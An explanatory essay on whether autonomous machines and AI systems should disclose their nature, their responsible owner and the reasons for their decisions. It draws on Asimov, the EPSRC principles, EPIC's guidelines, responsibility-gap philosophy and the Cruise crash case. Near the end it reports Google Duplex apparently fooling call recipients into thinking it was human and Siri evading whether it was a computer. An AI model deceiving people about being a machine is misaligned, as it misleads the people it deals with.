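# Should autonomous machines have to identify themselves and explain their decisions to the people they affect?

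## What is being asked of autonomous machines, and who first asked for it?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses some of its actions without a person directing each one. Examples include delivery drones, driverless cars, care robots, chatbots and software that scores loan applications, though the range of choices open to them varies widely. Engineers and lawmakers have long asked that such systems not hurt anyone. Since the 1970s, first in fiction and then in policy, people have also asked that these systems identify themselves and explain the basis of their decisions to the people those decisions affect.

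Suppose a small drone with a camera hovers over a back garden for ten minutes. Its operator may be standing two streets away, or may be a company that launched it on a schedule from another town. The woman who lives there would want to ask whose it is and why it is there, but she has nobody to ask. If a man were leaning over her fence with a camera, she could put both questions to him, and even if he refused to answer, she would have seen his face.

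### Asimov's laws and a Bulgarian addition

The best-known rules for robots don't cover either of her questions. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov introduced them in his short story "Runaround" (1942), as Roger Clarke notes in his study of them. In substance, they are as follows.

- First Law: a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
- Second Law: a robot must obey the orders that human beings give it, unless obeying would break the First Law.
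- Third Law: a robot must protect its own existence, so far as the other two laws permit.

Asimov's three laws cover only injury, obedience and self-preservation. He later placed a "Zeroth Law" above them to protect humanity as a whole, but that law is also about harm. The drone over the garden breaks none of these laws, because it hurts nobody, follows its owner's instructions and keeps clear of the trees.

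The Second Law comes closest to helping the neighbour, because it covers orders from any human being, not only the owner. She could order the drone to name its owner. But the owner could already have ordered it to keep quiet, and the law does not rank one person's order above another's, so Asimov's laws do not entitle her to an answer.

The Bulgarian novelist Lyuben Dilov supplied part of what was missing. In *Icarus's Way* (1974) he added a Fourth Law: "A robot must establish its identity as a robot in all cases." The reason given in the novel is practical. Designers had been spending heavily to make robots look as human as possible, misunderstandings followed, and the law put a stop to both. Dilov's robot has to declare what kind of thing it is. It does not have to declare which robot it is, or whose. (The computer scientist Toby Walsh has since proposed a real law with much the same content.)

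Another Bulgarian writer, Nikola Kesarovski, added a Fifth Law in a 1983 story, requiring a robot to know that it is a robot. In the story, a humanlike robot that had never established that it was a robot kills someone by hugging them too hard. The story is fanciful, but it contains a real design requirement, since a machine can report only the facts about itself that its makers have equipped it to report.

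### Rules for people instead of robots

De Cooman and Petit (2023), in *Asimov for Lawmakers*, call it strange that lawmakers so often cite Asimov's Three Laws to justify legislation on AI, since the robot stories describe those laws failing. Several groups have tried to write more usable rules, which the roboticist Alan Winfield collected in Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics* (2018). In an early set from 2009, Robin Murphy and David Woods apply the first law to people rather than robots. It forbids a human to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards.

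In September 2010 two British public research funders, the Arts and Humanities Research Council and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), brought together experts from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences to discuss robots in the real world. EPSRC's *Principles of robotics* records their view that Asimov's laws are fictional devices that would not work in practice, because a robot could not know every way in which a human might come to harm. More importantly, they thought, Asimov's laws are addressed to robots, when the proper subjects of any law are the humans who design and use robots.

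So the group wrote five rules for those humans. Three are familiar: robots should not be weapons, except for national security; they should comply with existing law, including privacy law; and they should be safe and secure. The other two concern identity. Under Principle 4, designers should not exploit vulnerable users through deception, and a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". Under Principle 5, the person legally responsible for a robot should be named or, in the version for general readers, it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot.

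The drafters had the most trouble with Principle 4. They worried that someone might grow attached to a robot toy or companion, and that the manufacturer might then claim it had needs that the owner would have to pay to meet. They thought it was sometimes desirable for a robot to appear intelligent and did not want to forbid it, but they wanted a guaranteed way to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*. They considered whether every robot should carry a visible bar code, or whether a parent who buys a robot for a child should be able to look up its functions in a database.

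For Principle 5 they compared cars with dogs. A British government agency records who is responsible for each car, whereas nobody has to register as the owner of a dog or cat. The group preferred the car model for robots, because the people a robot harms may want compensation as well as someone to stop it. The register might cover every robot, or only those without an obvious owner, such as one that roams outside a house or works in a hospital. The drone over the garden also has no obvious owner. A register would give the injured person someone to contact first, but it would not settle who was at fault, since a designer and a user might share the blame for a malfunction.

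None of the five principles requires anyone to give reasons. The closest they come is a remark in the commentary on Principle 4 that people should be able to find out what a robot is and "perhaps" what its makers built it to do. That might tell the neighbour that the drone is a roof-inspection model, but not why it is over her garden. The drafters claimed no legal force for the principles and offered them as a living document to provoke debate. They put them online in 2011, but formal publication came only in 2017, according to Robohub. The principles still have followers. The guidelines in Robohub's *The 5 Laws of Robotics* (2023) closely match them, and are called "laws" only because the public so strongly associates robots with Asimov.

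### Marrakech, October 2016

At a meeting of privacy regulators in Marrakech in October 2016, the demand that autonomous machines explain their decisions was added to the demand that they identify themselves. The meeting was the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners (ICDPPC), which brings together the officials who enforce privacy law around the world. The programme, ICDPPC's *In-depth Discussion Sessions* (2016), devoted most of a day to robotics and AI, with "Deep learning, unpredictability and the duty to explain" among the topics.

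The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2016) had prepared the background paper. It defines an autonomous machine as one that can perceive and react to its environment, plan and carry out tasks, operate without human intervention and find its way around. This definition is stricter than the subject usually needs, since it includes a robot vacuum cleaner but excludes a program that refuses loans.

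The paper also put two questions to the commissioners that bear on the drone. The first was who the data controller is, meaning the party legally responsible for the machine's use of personal data, when a machine teaches itself. The second was whether the law can go on exempting private, household use now that anyone can combine a camera drone with face recognition and tagged photographs from the internet. The EDPS was pessimistic about explaining decisions, warning that the logic behind a machine-learned prediction "may not be expressible in human terms".

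Marc Rotenberg spoke to this audience as president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties research centre in Washington. According to EPIC's newsletter, he argued for amending Asimov's rules to add that "a robot must always reveal the basis of its decision" and that "a robot must reveal its actual identity". The newsletter paraphrases a talk, so single words, such as the "always" that applies to reasons but not to identity, are weak evidence of his exact position. His reason, in EPIC's summary, was that drones and similar devices were gaining a privacy that only people should have.

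EPIC was suing the US Federal Aviation Administration over drone privacy that autumn. The same newsletter reported that the agency had never finished a drone privacy study that Congress had ordered, which was due in July 2015, and had gone ahead with commercial drone rules that lacked privacy safeguards. Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Poses Data Privacy Challenges* (2016) reported that the commissioners, officials from more than 60 countries, had a broader concern about the unpredictable results of robotics and machine learning.

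Like Asimov, Rotenberg placed the duty on the robot. Read literally, his amendments are open to the British group's objection that a robot cannot be the subject of a law. They make better sense as demands on whoever builds and runs the machine. Their scope also widened when EPIC's *Pew Research Center Releases Report on Algorithms* (2017) restated both as requirements on "autonomous devices" in response to a report about biased algorithms, many of which have no physical body.

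### The Universal Guidelines for AI

Two years after Marrakech, the commissioners met in Brussels. There The Public Voice, an EPIC project that brings civil society groups into such meetings, announced the twelve principles of its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Two of them take up Rotenberg's pair. The Right to Transparency gives every individual "the right to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them", including "the factors, the logic, and techniques that produced the outcome". The Identification Obligation requires that the public know which institution is responsible for an AI system.

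Here individuals hold the rights, and the obligations fall on the institutions that fund, develop and deploy AI, no longer on the robot. The two demands are Rotenberg's, but these institutions have to meet them, as the British group had insisted.

The principle mentions only the institution's identity. The drafters' commentary, The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018), says the AI system's identity should also be made clear, because such a system typically holds a great deal of information about an individual, who may not even know who operates it. Neither text expressly requires a chatbot to disclose that it is one, which was all that Dilov's law required.

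The memorandum acknowledges that the right to reasons was not new, citing elements of it in the US Privacy Act of 1974 (the year of Dilov's novel) and in European data protection law. The duty to explain therefore comes less from robot stories than from rules about files and the adverse decisions that officials and lenders base on them. The Guidelines are not binding, although over 250 experts and 60 organisations have endorsed them, according to EPIC's *AI and Human Rights*.

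### What "identity" can mean

Rotenberg's phrase "actual identity" does not specify what a machine would have to reveal. At least three different facts could satisfy it, and a person may need only one of them.

Disclosure of artificial nature means telling a person that they are dealing with a machine. Dilov asked for this, and it is also part of the British Principle 4. It matters on the telephone or in a chat window, where the words could come from a human or a machine. It is worthless for the drone in the garden, because nobody mistakes a drone for a person.

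Identifying the machine means making it possible to tell which particular machine or software agent acted. Suppose a firm runs two hundred identical delivery robots, each painted with the firm's name, and one knocks down a cyclist. She knows whom to complain to, but she still needs to know which robot hit her, because its logs and repair history are her evidence. A visible serial number would be enough to identify it. Software is harder to identify because a thousand copies of a program may be running at once, and an update may change them all overnight.

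Identifying the responsible party means making known the person or institution accountable for the machine. The neighbour wants this when she asks whose drone it is, and the British Principle 5 and the Identification Obligation require it. There may be more than one responsible party. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale's version of the rule, which Brooklyn Law School's *The New Laws* reproduces, covers a machine's creators, controllers and owners, and these can be three different companies. A serial number doesn't identify any of them unless somebody keeps a register linking it to them.

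The memorandum to the Guidelines describes identification as the foundation of AI accountability. An actor is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. With a name, the neighbour knows whom to question, but to judge the answer she also needs to know something about why the machine did what it did.

### One decision or the whole system

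An explanation of a decision gives the factors and reasoning that led to one particular outcome, while a description of a system covers how it works in general. If the neighbour reads on a manufacturer's website that this model inspects roofs and hovers when it loses its satellite signal, she has a description, which helps her decide whether such machines should fly over gardens at all. The operator would give her an explanation by telling her that the drone lost its signal at ten past two on the way to a house further down the road. That would help her decide whether to complain about this flight.

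Drafters have often asked for explanations of both the system and its individual decisions. In January 2017, the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, issued principles, which Robohub reprints. They encourage explanations of "the procedures followed by the algorithm and the specific decisions that are made". The Right to Transparency in the Universal Guidelines starts from a single decision, but the "techniques" it lists belong to the system. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the National Science Foundation* (2018), filed three days after the Guidelines appeared, adds the data and the "human agents" behind the outcome to the list. On that reading, a full statement of reasons would also name people, so the duty to explain would overlap with the duty to identify.

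The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, also published the Asilomar principles in January 2017. They include a narrower demand, that if an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why. An investigator could meet this demand without speaking to the victim.

The Public Voice concedes that an individual may be unable to interpret the basis of a particular decision, but holds that an explanation must still be possible. The ACM council holds institutions responsible for decisions made by their algorithms, even where nobody can feasibly explain in detail how the algorithms reached the result. Under the ACM's rule, a bank could not escape responsibility for a refusal by pleading that its software's decisions cannot be explained.

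### Users and affected people

A user chooses to operate a machine or to deal with it. An affected person is anyone whose safety, rights, opportunities or choices a machine's action changes, whether or not that person uses the machine. A passenger in a driverless car is both. A cyclist in the next lane, a neighbour under a drone and a job applicant whose CV a program rejects before any person reads it are affected but are not users. EPIC points out that members of the public are often unaware that AI systems make decisions about them, and its American examples include bail, sentencing, public benefits, hiring and credit.

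The early proposals varied in how clearly they specified who should receive a disclosure. The British Principle 4 protects "vulnerable users", and its commentary covers only people who own or interact with a robot. The commentary on Principle 5 does mention "people affected", in connection with compensation. Rotenberg's amendments, as EPIC reported them, require a robot to make disclosures without specifying to whom. The Universal Guidelines are the clearest, giving the reasons for a decision to the individual it concerns and the name of the institution to everyone.

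The choice of recipient changes what a designer has to build. A chatbot can identify itself to its user in its first line. The cyclist and the neighbour have no conversation with the machine, and the applicant may not know there was one. A disclosure meant for them has to take some other form, such as a mark legible from the ground, a radio signal, an entry in a public register, or a notice sent with the refusal.

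## Why would autonomy shift policy from physical safety to accountability?

Anyone who wants autonomous machines to identify and explain themselves has to show why rules against injury are not enough. Legislators wrote those rules for machines like lathes, lifts and cars, and the test is whether a product hurts people. A machine that chooses its own actions can also treat people badly without physically injuring them. The argument from there to accountability has five steps, though few writers set out all of them.

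1. Safety rules test a product's physical effects, and regulators judge the rules by counting injuries.
2. Autonomous machines also wrong people without injuring them, by watching them, refusing them something, misleading them or sorting them into categories.
3. When a human being on the scene did these things, the affected person could recognise that human being and ask for reasons.
4. Autonomy removes the human being from the scene.
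5. Therefore rules should restore what the affected person lost, namely somebody to recognise and somebody to ask.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that the chance to recognise and question somebody was worth the effort of restoring it. Most people would accept that for a police officer, but fewer would for a child with a toy drone.

A safety agency can overlook harms that aren't physical. In Brookings' *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), the law professor Ryan Calo writes that when Americans began to worry about civilian drones and privacy, Federal Aviation Administration officials at first replied that the agency's expertise was in safety, not civil liberties. The agency took up privacy only under heavy outside pressure. This doesn't mean that the law had no rule against the harm, since privacy and discrimination law forbid many wrongs that cause no physical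 injury. The bigger problem for someone under a drone is the lack of a person to apply those laws to.

Watching is the hardest wrong on the list to establish. Suppose only a program ever processes the drone's footage. On the standard legal view, she has lost no privacy, because nobody has learned anything about her. Kerr (2019) rejected that view in *Schrödinger's Robot*, arguing that a person loses privacy when another party gains knowledge of her, and that a machine can form reliable beliefs about people and act on them without being conscious. If the drone's software records a trampoline in her garden and an insurer's program raises her premium overnight, it would be odd to deny that something had learned about the trampoline. Kerr claimed only that machines can diminish privacy, and left open when doing so wrongs anybody. The insurance example suggests that it wrongs her when she has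 to pay more because of a judgement she doesn't know about and cannot correct.

Other technologies also take people off the scene. *Accountability for the Actions of Robots* (Calo, Chizeck and colleagues, 2018) sorts robots by how much a human controls them, and notes that most military drones have a pilot, who may be in Texas while the aircraft flies over Central Asia. Elizabeth Joh, a legal scholar on the same panel, observed that the car and the two-way radio had already removed police officers from neighbourhoods. A remotely piloted drone would also leave the woman in the garden with nobody to ask.

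Someone who finds the pilot of a remotely flown drone can learn why it stopped where it did, because the pilot stopped it. The owner of an autonomous drone may have no idea. Distance between a machine and its operator is enough to support a duty to identify, while autonomy adds a separate case for a duty to explain, because there may be nobody who ever had a reason for that particular act. Joh gives the example of police officers, who have latitude to use force under American law partly because they may fear for their lives. A robot has no such fear, so a standard justification for force no longer applies when a robot takes the officer's place.

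Human decision-makers were not always approachable. Long before software made lending decisions, banks sent form letters to rejected borrowers, who never met the clerk. In cases like that, automation did not take away a person the borrower could question, so a duty to explain needs a justification other than the loss of that person.

### Accountability as a relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about the institutions of the European Union, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave the definition that makes the argument easiest to test. He complained that "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions, and limited the word to the relation already described, in which an actor answers for its conduct and may face consequences. He called the party that questions and judges the actor the forum.

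The forum can be a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist. It need not have hired or appointed the actor, which matters here because affected people usually have no contract with the firm whose machine affects them. The consequences can be informal, like a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose misconduct and leave parliament to act. But Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

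The two kinds of concealment damage this process in different places.

| Stage | Nobody knows who the actor is | The actor is known, but not its reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | The forum has nobody to demand an account from | The forum learns what happened but not why |
| Questioning | Questions have no addressee | The actor can answer only about the outcome |
| Judgement and consequences | The forum can condemn the act, but nobody pays for it | The forum can punish a bad outcome, but struggles to tell bad luck from a bad rule |

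People can't begin to hold anyone accountable for a machine's actions if they can't find out whose machine it is. Hidden reasons cause difficulty later, and how much depends on the case. A court can make a company pay for a collision without understanding the company's software. But a woman refused a loan would mostly be disputing the reason, and she can't tell from the refusal whether she earned too little or the program marked down her postcode.

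On this definition, the actor has to be a person or organisation behind the drone. The drone itself can transmit data, but it has no obligations and is no worse off if it gives a bad account of its actions.

### Do machines have privacy that only people should have?

Rotenberg thought drones were wrongly gaining privacy, which EPIC's summary describes as "control over identity and secrecy of thought". The reasoning seems to be that a woman walking down a street owes passers-by neither her name nor her reasons for being there, so a stranger who demanded them would be intruding. An unmarked drone with a secret flight program is just as inscrutable, but on this view demanding the same information about it wrongs nobody, because a drone has no dignity or inner life.

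The secrets a drone would reveal by identifying itself or explaining its decisions usually belong to its owner, who also decides whether to paint a number on it. The owner may be a teenager who does not want strangers to learn her address, or a company that does not want rivals to copy its routing software. These interests still matter even though machines have no privacy rights, and a privacy organisation has particular reason to care about the teenager.

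A narrower principle survives the objection, which is that owners should not gain more concealment by sending a machine than by going in person. A man who leans over a fence with a camera at least shows his face, so a drone's owner should give up roughly as much anonymity. That might mean a number that an authority can trace, and need not mean a name and address that everyone can read. The same principle gives little support to a duty to explain, because the man at the fence can refuse to explain himself.

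"Secrecy of thought" is also a misleading term when nobody knows what a machine has learned. A neural network learns by adjusting large numbers of numerical weights, and Matthias pointed out in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can read what it has learned from them. Its makers have to infer this by testing it, much as people rely on examinations and rituals of introduction because they cannot see into one another's heads. Researchers have since learned to read parts of such networks, but an order to reveal what they still cannot read will not produce it.

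### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, a programmer turned philosopher, was mainly concerned with blame. On the account he used, people can justly hold someone responsible only if that person controlled what happened and knew the relevant facts. With an ordinary product, the instructions determine who had control. A man who burns his house down while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

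Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory disrupt this division. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts by trial and error to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer did not choose the settings that stranded him, because the system had changed them since installation. The manufacturer also could not have removed every such error in advance, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child.

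Matthias concluded that in such cases nobody has enough control to deserve the blame. Societies could either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap," in which a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war by imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Blaming its programmers would be unfair if they had warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets. The commanding officer sent it out but did not pick the target, and the more autonomous the machine is, the less fair it is to blame the officer. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Yet Sparrow also held that the dead soldiers' relatives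 have a right to know who was responsible and what the reasons were, which is nearly what Rotenberg wanted from drones. Since nobody could give the relatives these answers, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

If nobody is responsible for an autonomous machine's decision, neither a nameplate nor a flight log can show who is to blame. A rule that reveals the owner's name would only lead to a person who can truthfully deny having made the choice. Advocates of accountability rules often cite this "responsibility gap", but their rules work better if the gap's critics are right and someone is responsible.

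*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts fatalists, who think nothing can close the gap, with deflationists, who think existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) argue against the idea that responsibility requires control at the moment of harm. A driver who knows she has epilepsy, drives anyway and injures a cyclist during a seizure is responsible even though she had no control of the car, because she knowingly took the risk. They say the same of a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, since he can foresee the kind of accident that happens even if he cannot predict the particular one. They admit that their argument does not cover harms of a kind that nobody could have foreseen.

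In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that too many people are responsible when an autonomous machine causes harm, rather than no one, as Matthias had argued. He starts from Bernard Williams's story of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener argues that the driver still owes the parents an answer, because he caused a harm that drivers have an obligation to guard against. Dismissing the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would disrespect them. If an autonomous lorry kills the child, everyone whose work helped to cause the crash owes the parents an answer, which could include engineers, testers, regulators and the owner.

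This account fits the two duties much better than the gap does, because it leaves people who can be identified. It also changes what they have to explain. Kiener distinguishes answering for a harm from giving a detailed technical report of it. An engineer can tell the family what she tested and why she thought it was enough, even if she cannot trace the calculation that led to the death.

In practice, when a dozen people each owe an answer, each can wait for the others to give it. Lauwaert and Oimann discuss this as the problem of many hands, using the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* as their example. It capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, and nearly 200 people died. A crewman had slept while the doors stood open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had left out warning lights. Many people were responsible, but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what. A register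 like the one the British group imagined would at least settle who has to answer first.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could fill the gap by signing a "blank check", agreeing beforehand to accept responsibility for whatever the machine does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the military chain of command can already allocate responsibility. A delivery firm, which lacks military ranks, would need a rule specifying whom to appoint. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates any such gap.

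Danaher (2022), by contrast, welcomes some responsibility gaps in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and it may be a mercy to let a machine make them. A doctor might be glad not to have chosen which patient got the last ventilator. The family of a patient who didn't get it could accept that nobody is to blame and still want, and be given, an explanation of how the machine chose.

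Matthias later described the problem in more political terms. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman near the corner of Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. Engineers whom Cruise hired afterwards found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to pull over out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was.

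This was a safety failure, and Cruise responded with an ordinary safety remedy, recalling 950 cars to change their software. Regulators also complained about what Cruise had told them. Cruise staff met officials the day after the crash, when many people at the company already knew about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated at Cruise's request, found that staff had meant to show the video without explaining it. Poor internet connections kept some officials from seeing all of it, and nobody told them what they had missed.

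California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, said it had seen only the footage up to the first stop and had learned of the rest from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety.

Three penalties followed in 2024. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, settled for $112,500 over incomplete information from Cruise. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, imposed a $1.5 million penalty for crash reports that left out the dragging. In November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine in return for a deferred prosecution. All three penalties were for what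 Cruise had reported, not for hitting the woman. Cruise's admission was more damaging than Quinn Emanuel's earlier findings, which blamed the failures on poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and did not find an intention to mislead.

In Bovens's terms, Cruise was a known actor facing several forums with real powers, but the process failed at the informing stage. A human taxi driver might also have lied, but officials could have questioned the driver separately from the employer. With no driver, the company held the video, the logs and the only inside account of what the car had done. To that extent, the case supports the argument from autonomy.

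In other ways the Cruise case fits the argument badly. Nobody could question the human driver of the first car, who fled, while the autonomous car stayed at the scene with a recording. Officials also needed the missing facts to decide whether Cruise's cars were safe, so safety regulation depended on accountability rather than being replaced by it.

### Safety rules have not gone away

The word "shift" is therefore misleading, as current law shows. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 to apply from January 2027, is mostly about physical hazards and the guards and controls that prevent them. But it has new provisions for machines that keep learning. Manufacturers must make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and to keep the data for a year, so that a national authority can check them. Where relevant, they must also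 design such machines to communicate to operators what they will do and why.

American federal vehicle standards still cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. In 2021 NHTSA also ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, an order that Cruise broke and that the agency loosened in 2025. California has gone further towards giving police and emergency crews someone to deal with in place of a driver. Police there had nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, they can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, and driverless cars must have a voice link that lets emergency crews reach a human operator.

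The advocates of accountability never proposed to drop safety either. The twelve Universal Guidelines that EPIC urged on the National Science Foundation include a duty to assess public safety risks and install safety controls. On the best reading of the argument, autonomy makes accountability a second goal of policy alongside safety. The European provisions leave much of that second goal unmet, because they give records to authorities and explanations to operators but neither to a visitor whom a machine knocks over on the factory floor.

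### Paying victims without explaining anything

A lawyer might reply that victims mostly need money, and that the law can get it to them without anyone explaining the machine's decision. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) says that an ordinary negligence claim depends on causation, foreseeability and a duty of care. Foreseeability is hard to prove when a machine has surprised its own makers. Strict liability avoids this problem by making a defendant pay without proof of fault. It would also address Calo's worry that the law might leave "victims without perpetrators" and that people who never pay for the harm their robots cause will use robots more than they should.

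This is a good proposal for collisions. Press reports put Cruise's settlement with the injured woman at between $8 million and $12 million, several times the total fines, and she did not need to understand the crash-detection software to receive it. Once a victim has an identified defendant and adequate payment, explaining the software adds less than it would in other cases.

But strict liability still requires some way to identify the responsible party, because a claim needs a defendant. It also usually covers only certain kinds of damage. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data. Under its recitals, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger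 liability. So it would not compensate the woman under the drone, or a job applicant whom a program had rejected because of her race. Even an injured claimant must normally show that the product was defective, so the directive lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence.

Strict liability can compensate people without giving them an explanation. Evidence of care makes no difference to the result, so the defendant has no need to give any. In Kiener's lorry driver example, an insurer could pay the parents in full while the driver refused to speak to them. On Kiener's view, the driver would still owe them an answer, and few parents seem likely to disagree.

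### Seeing without the power to act

Even if companies name themselves and publish their reasons, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford warned in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that such openness may change nothing. People can see how a system works and still have no power to change it. Organisations can bury an important fact among thousands of trivial ones. Reading the code may also reveal little about a system that includes data, institutions and users. Bovens had already argued that open government is a prerequisite of accountability, because it can give a forum the information it needs, but does not ensure that a forum will examine it.

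Advocates of the two duties can accept all this, since they need only claim that disclosure is necessary, not sufficient. But accepting it commits them to more legislation. To create accountability, a legislature must also decide who may ask questions, who must answer them, and what happens if an answer is inadequate. The missing footage mattered in California because the Department of Motor Vehicles could take away a permit. If the woman in the garden reads a number off the drone and calls a complaints line that nobody answers, she has a way to identify the operator but not to hold it accountable.

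### Who should bear the duties

Rotenberg's amendments took the form "a robot must". A law worded that way might benefit the people responsible for the robot. Bryson (2016) recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the academics who worked on the British principles were struck by how eagerly people invest their own identity in machines. She feared that corporations and governments would exploit this by setting robots up as responsible in their place.

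In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, Chesterman (2020) argues that the accountability gaps this would fill are often overstated. He also objects that it would move responsibility away from existing people and companies, and give them a reason to shift their risks onto the robots. If a robot had no assets, people could win lawsuits against it without its maker paying anything. Companies already use subsidiaries in a similar way. Legislators tolerate this because it encourages investment, though courts can sometimes hold a subsidiary's owners liable.

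Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is at least a partial example. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some blame, since watching the road was her job, but Uber had chosen to switch off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. A rule that simply names "the operator" as responsible could produce more cases like hers.

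The car register that the British group favoured is a better model because the car carries the plate but its keeper has the legal duties. A drone or chatbot can likewise carry a disclosure, while whoever controls how the machine is built and used has the duty to disclose and faces the penalty for a false disclosure.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a case that this model does not cover, in which an AI agent with no identifiable owner causes harm. For example, a trading program might keep running on rented servers after the person who launched it had disappeared. The paper proposes developing ways to hold either the agent itself or some associated entity accountable. Authorities could stop the damage by freezing the program's funds or having its servers shut down. They could do either without treating the program as a person, just as a council can tow an abandoned car, but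 nobody would have answered to the victims. Requiring a registered responsible party before launch would prevent many of these cases, though it would be least effective against people who meant to disappear.

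## Why should a machine have to say that it is a machine?

The easiest fact for a machine to disclose is that it is a machine, since nobody has to keep a register for that. In *Turing's Red Flag*, Walsh (2015) proposed a two-part law based on Dilov's rule for fictional robots.

The first part requires makers to design an autonomous system so that people are unlikely to mistake it for anything else. The second requires the system to identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent. Walsh meant "agent" to include machines, because someone who sends a bot to haggle over a car would want it to be told whether the dealer is a bot too. The name honours Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 testing a machine's intelligence by seeing whether it can pass for a person in conversation.

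### The red flag

The flag comes from the British Locomotive Act of 1865, which required somebody carrying a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. Parliament dropped the rule in 1896. Walsh admits that the law restricted vehicles more than safety required and that the railways profited from it. He defends only the idea behind it, that the public has a right to be warned about a new technology until society has adjusted.

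The analogy is weaker than it looks, because people in 1865 could already tell a steam engine from a horse and the flag only warned them of danger. A warning about something new also becomes unnecessary once people are used to it, and Walsh accepts that society may repeal his law once AI is normal. But people most need a rule against deception when convincing machines are everywhere. His other precedent, a 2004 California law, fits better. It banned the public display of toy guns unless they were clear or brightly coloured, so that police officers would not take them for real ones.

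Walsh gives four examples. Driverless cars could carry special plates, as learner drivers' cars do, or flash a magenta light, so that other drivers could predict when they would stop at a changing light or slow down at a diversion. When he asked Apple's assistant Siri whether it was a computer, it answered that it could "neither confirm nor deny" its existential status. Online poker sites ban bots, which never tire and compute odds accurately. The Associated Press publishes company earnings reports written by a program. Walsh would like to know when a program wrote what he is reading, but he calls this a grey area because few readers need a label on a table of share prices.

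The reasons behind these examples differ. The argument for marking autonomous cars is that other drivers could better predict what they will do. This could backfire, because a driver who knows that a car will always give way can cut in front of it. The argument for identifying poker bots is that it is fairer to the other players. Only Siri's answer comes close to a lie, and few people in 2015 would have believed it. A general duty for machines to identify themselves would have to rest on a reason why it is wrong to leave people mistaken about what they are dealing with.

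### A telephone call to a hair salon

On 8 May 2018 Google presented Duplex, a system that telephones businesses to book appointments. *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) explained that the system said "hmm" and "uh" partly to signal that it was still processing, and that people in user studies found conversations with these sounds more natural. Google played recordings of calls to a hair salon and a restaurant. According to Scientific American's *So, Umm, Google Duplex's Chatter Is Not Quite Human*, Duplex apparently fooled the people who answered. After an outcry, Google promised that the product would have "disclosure built in", but BuzzFeed News could not get the company to explain what that meant (*Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*).

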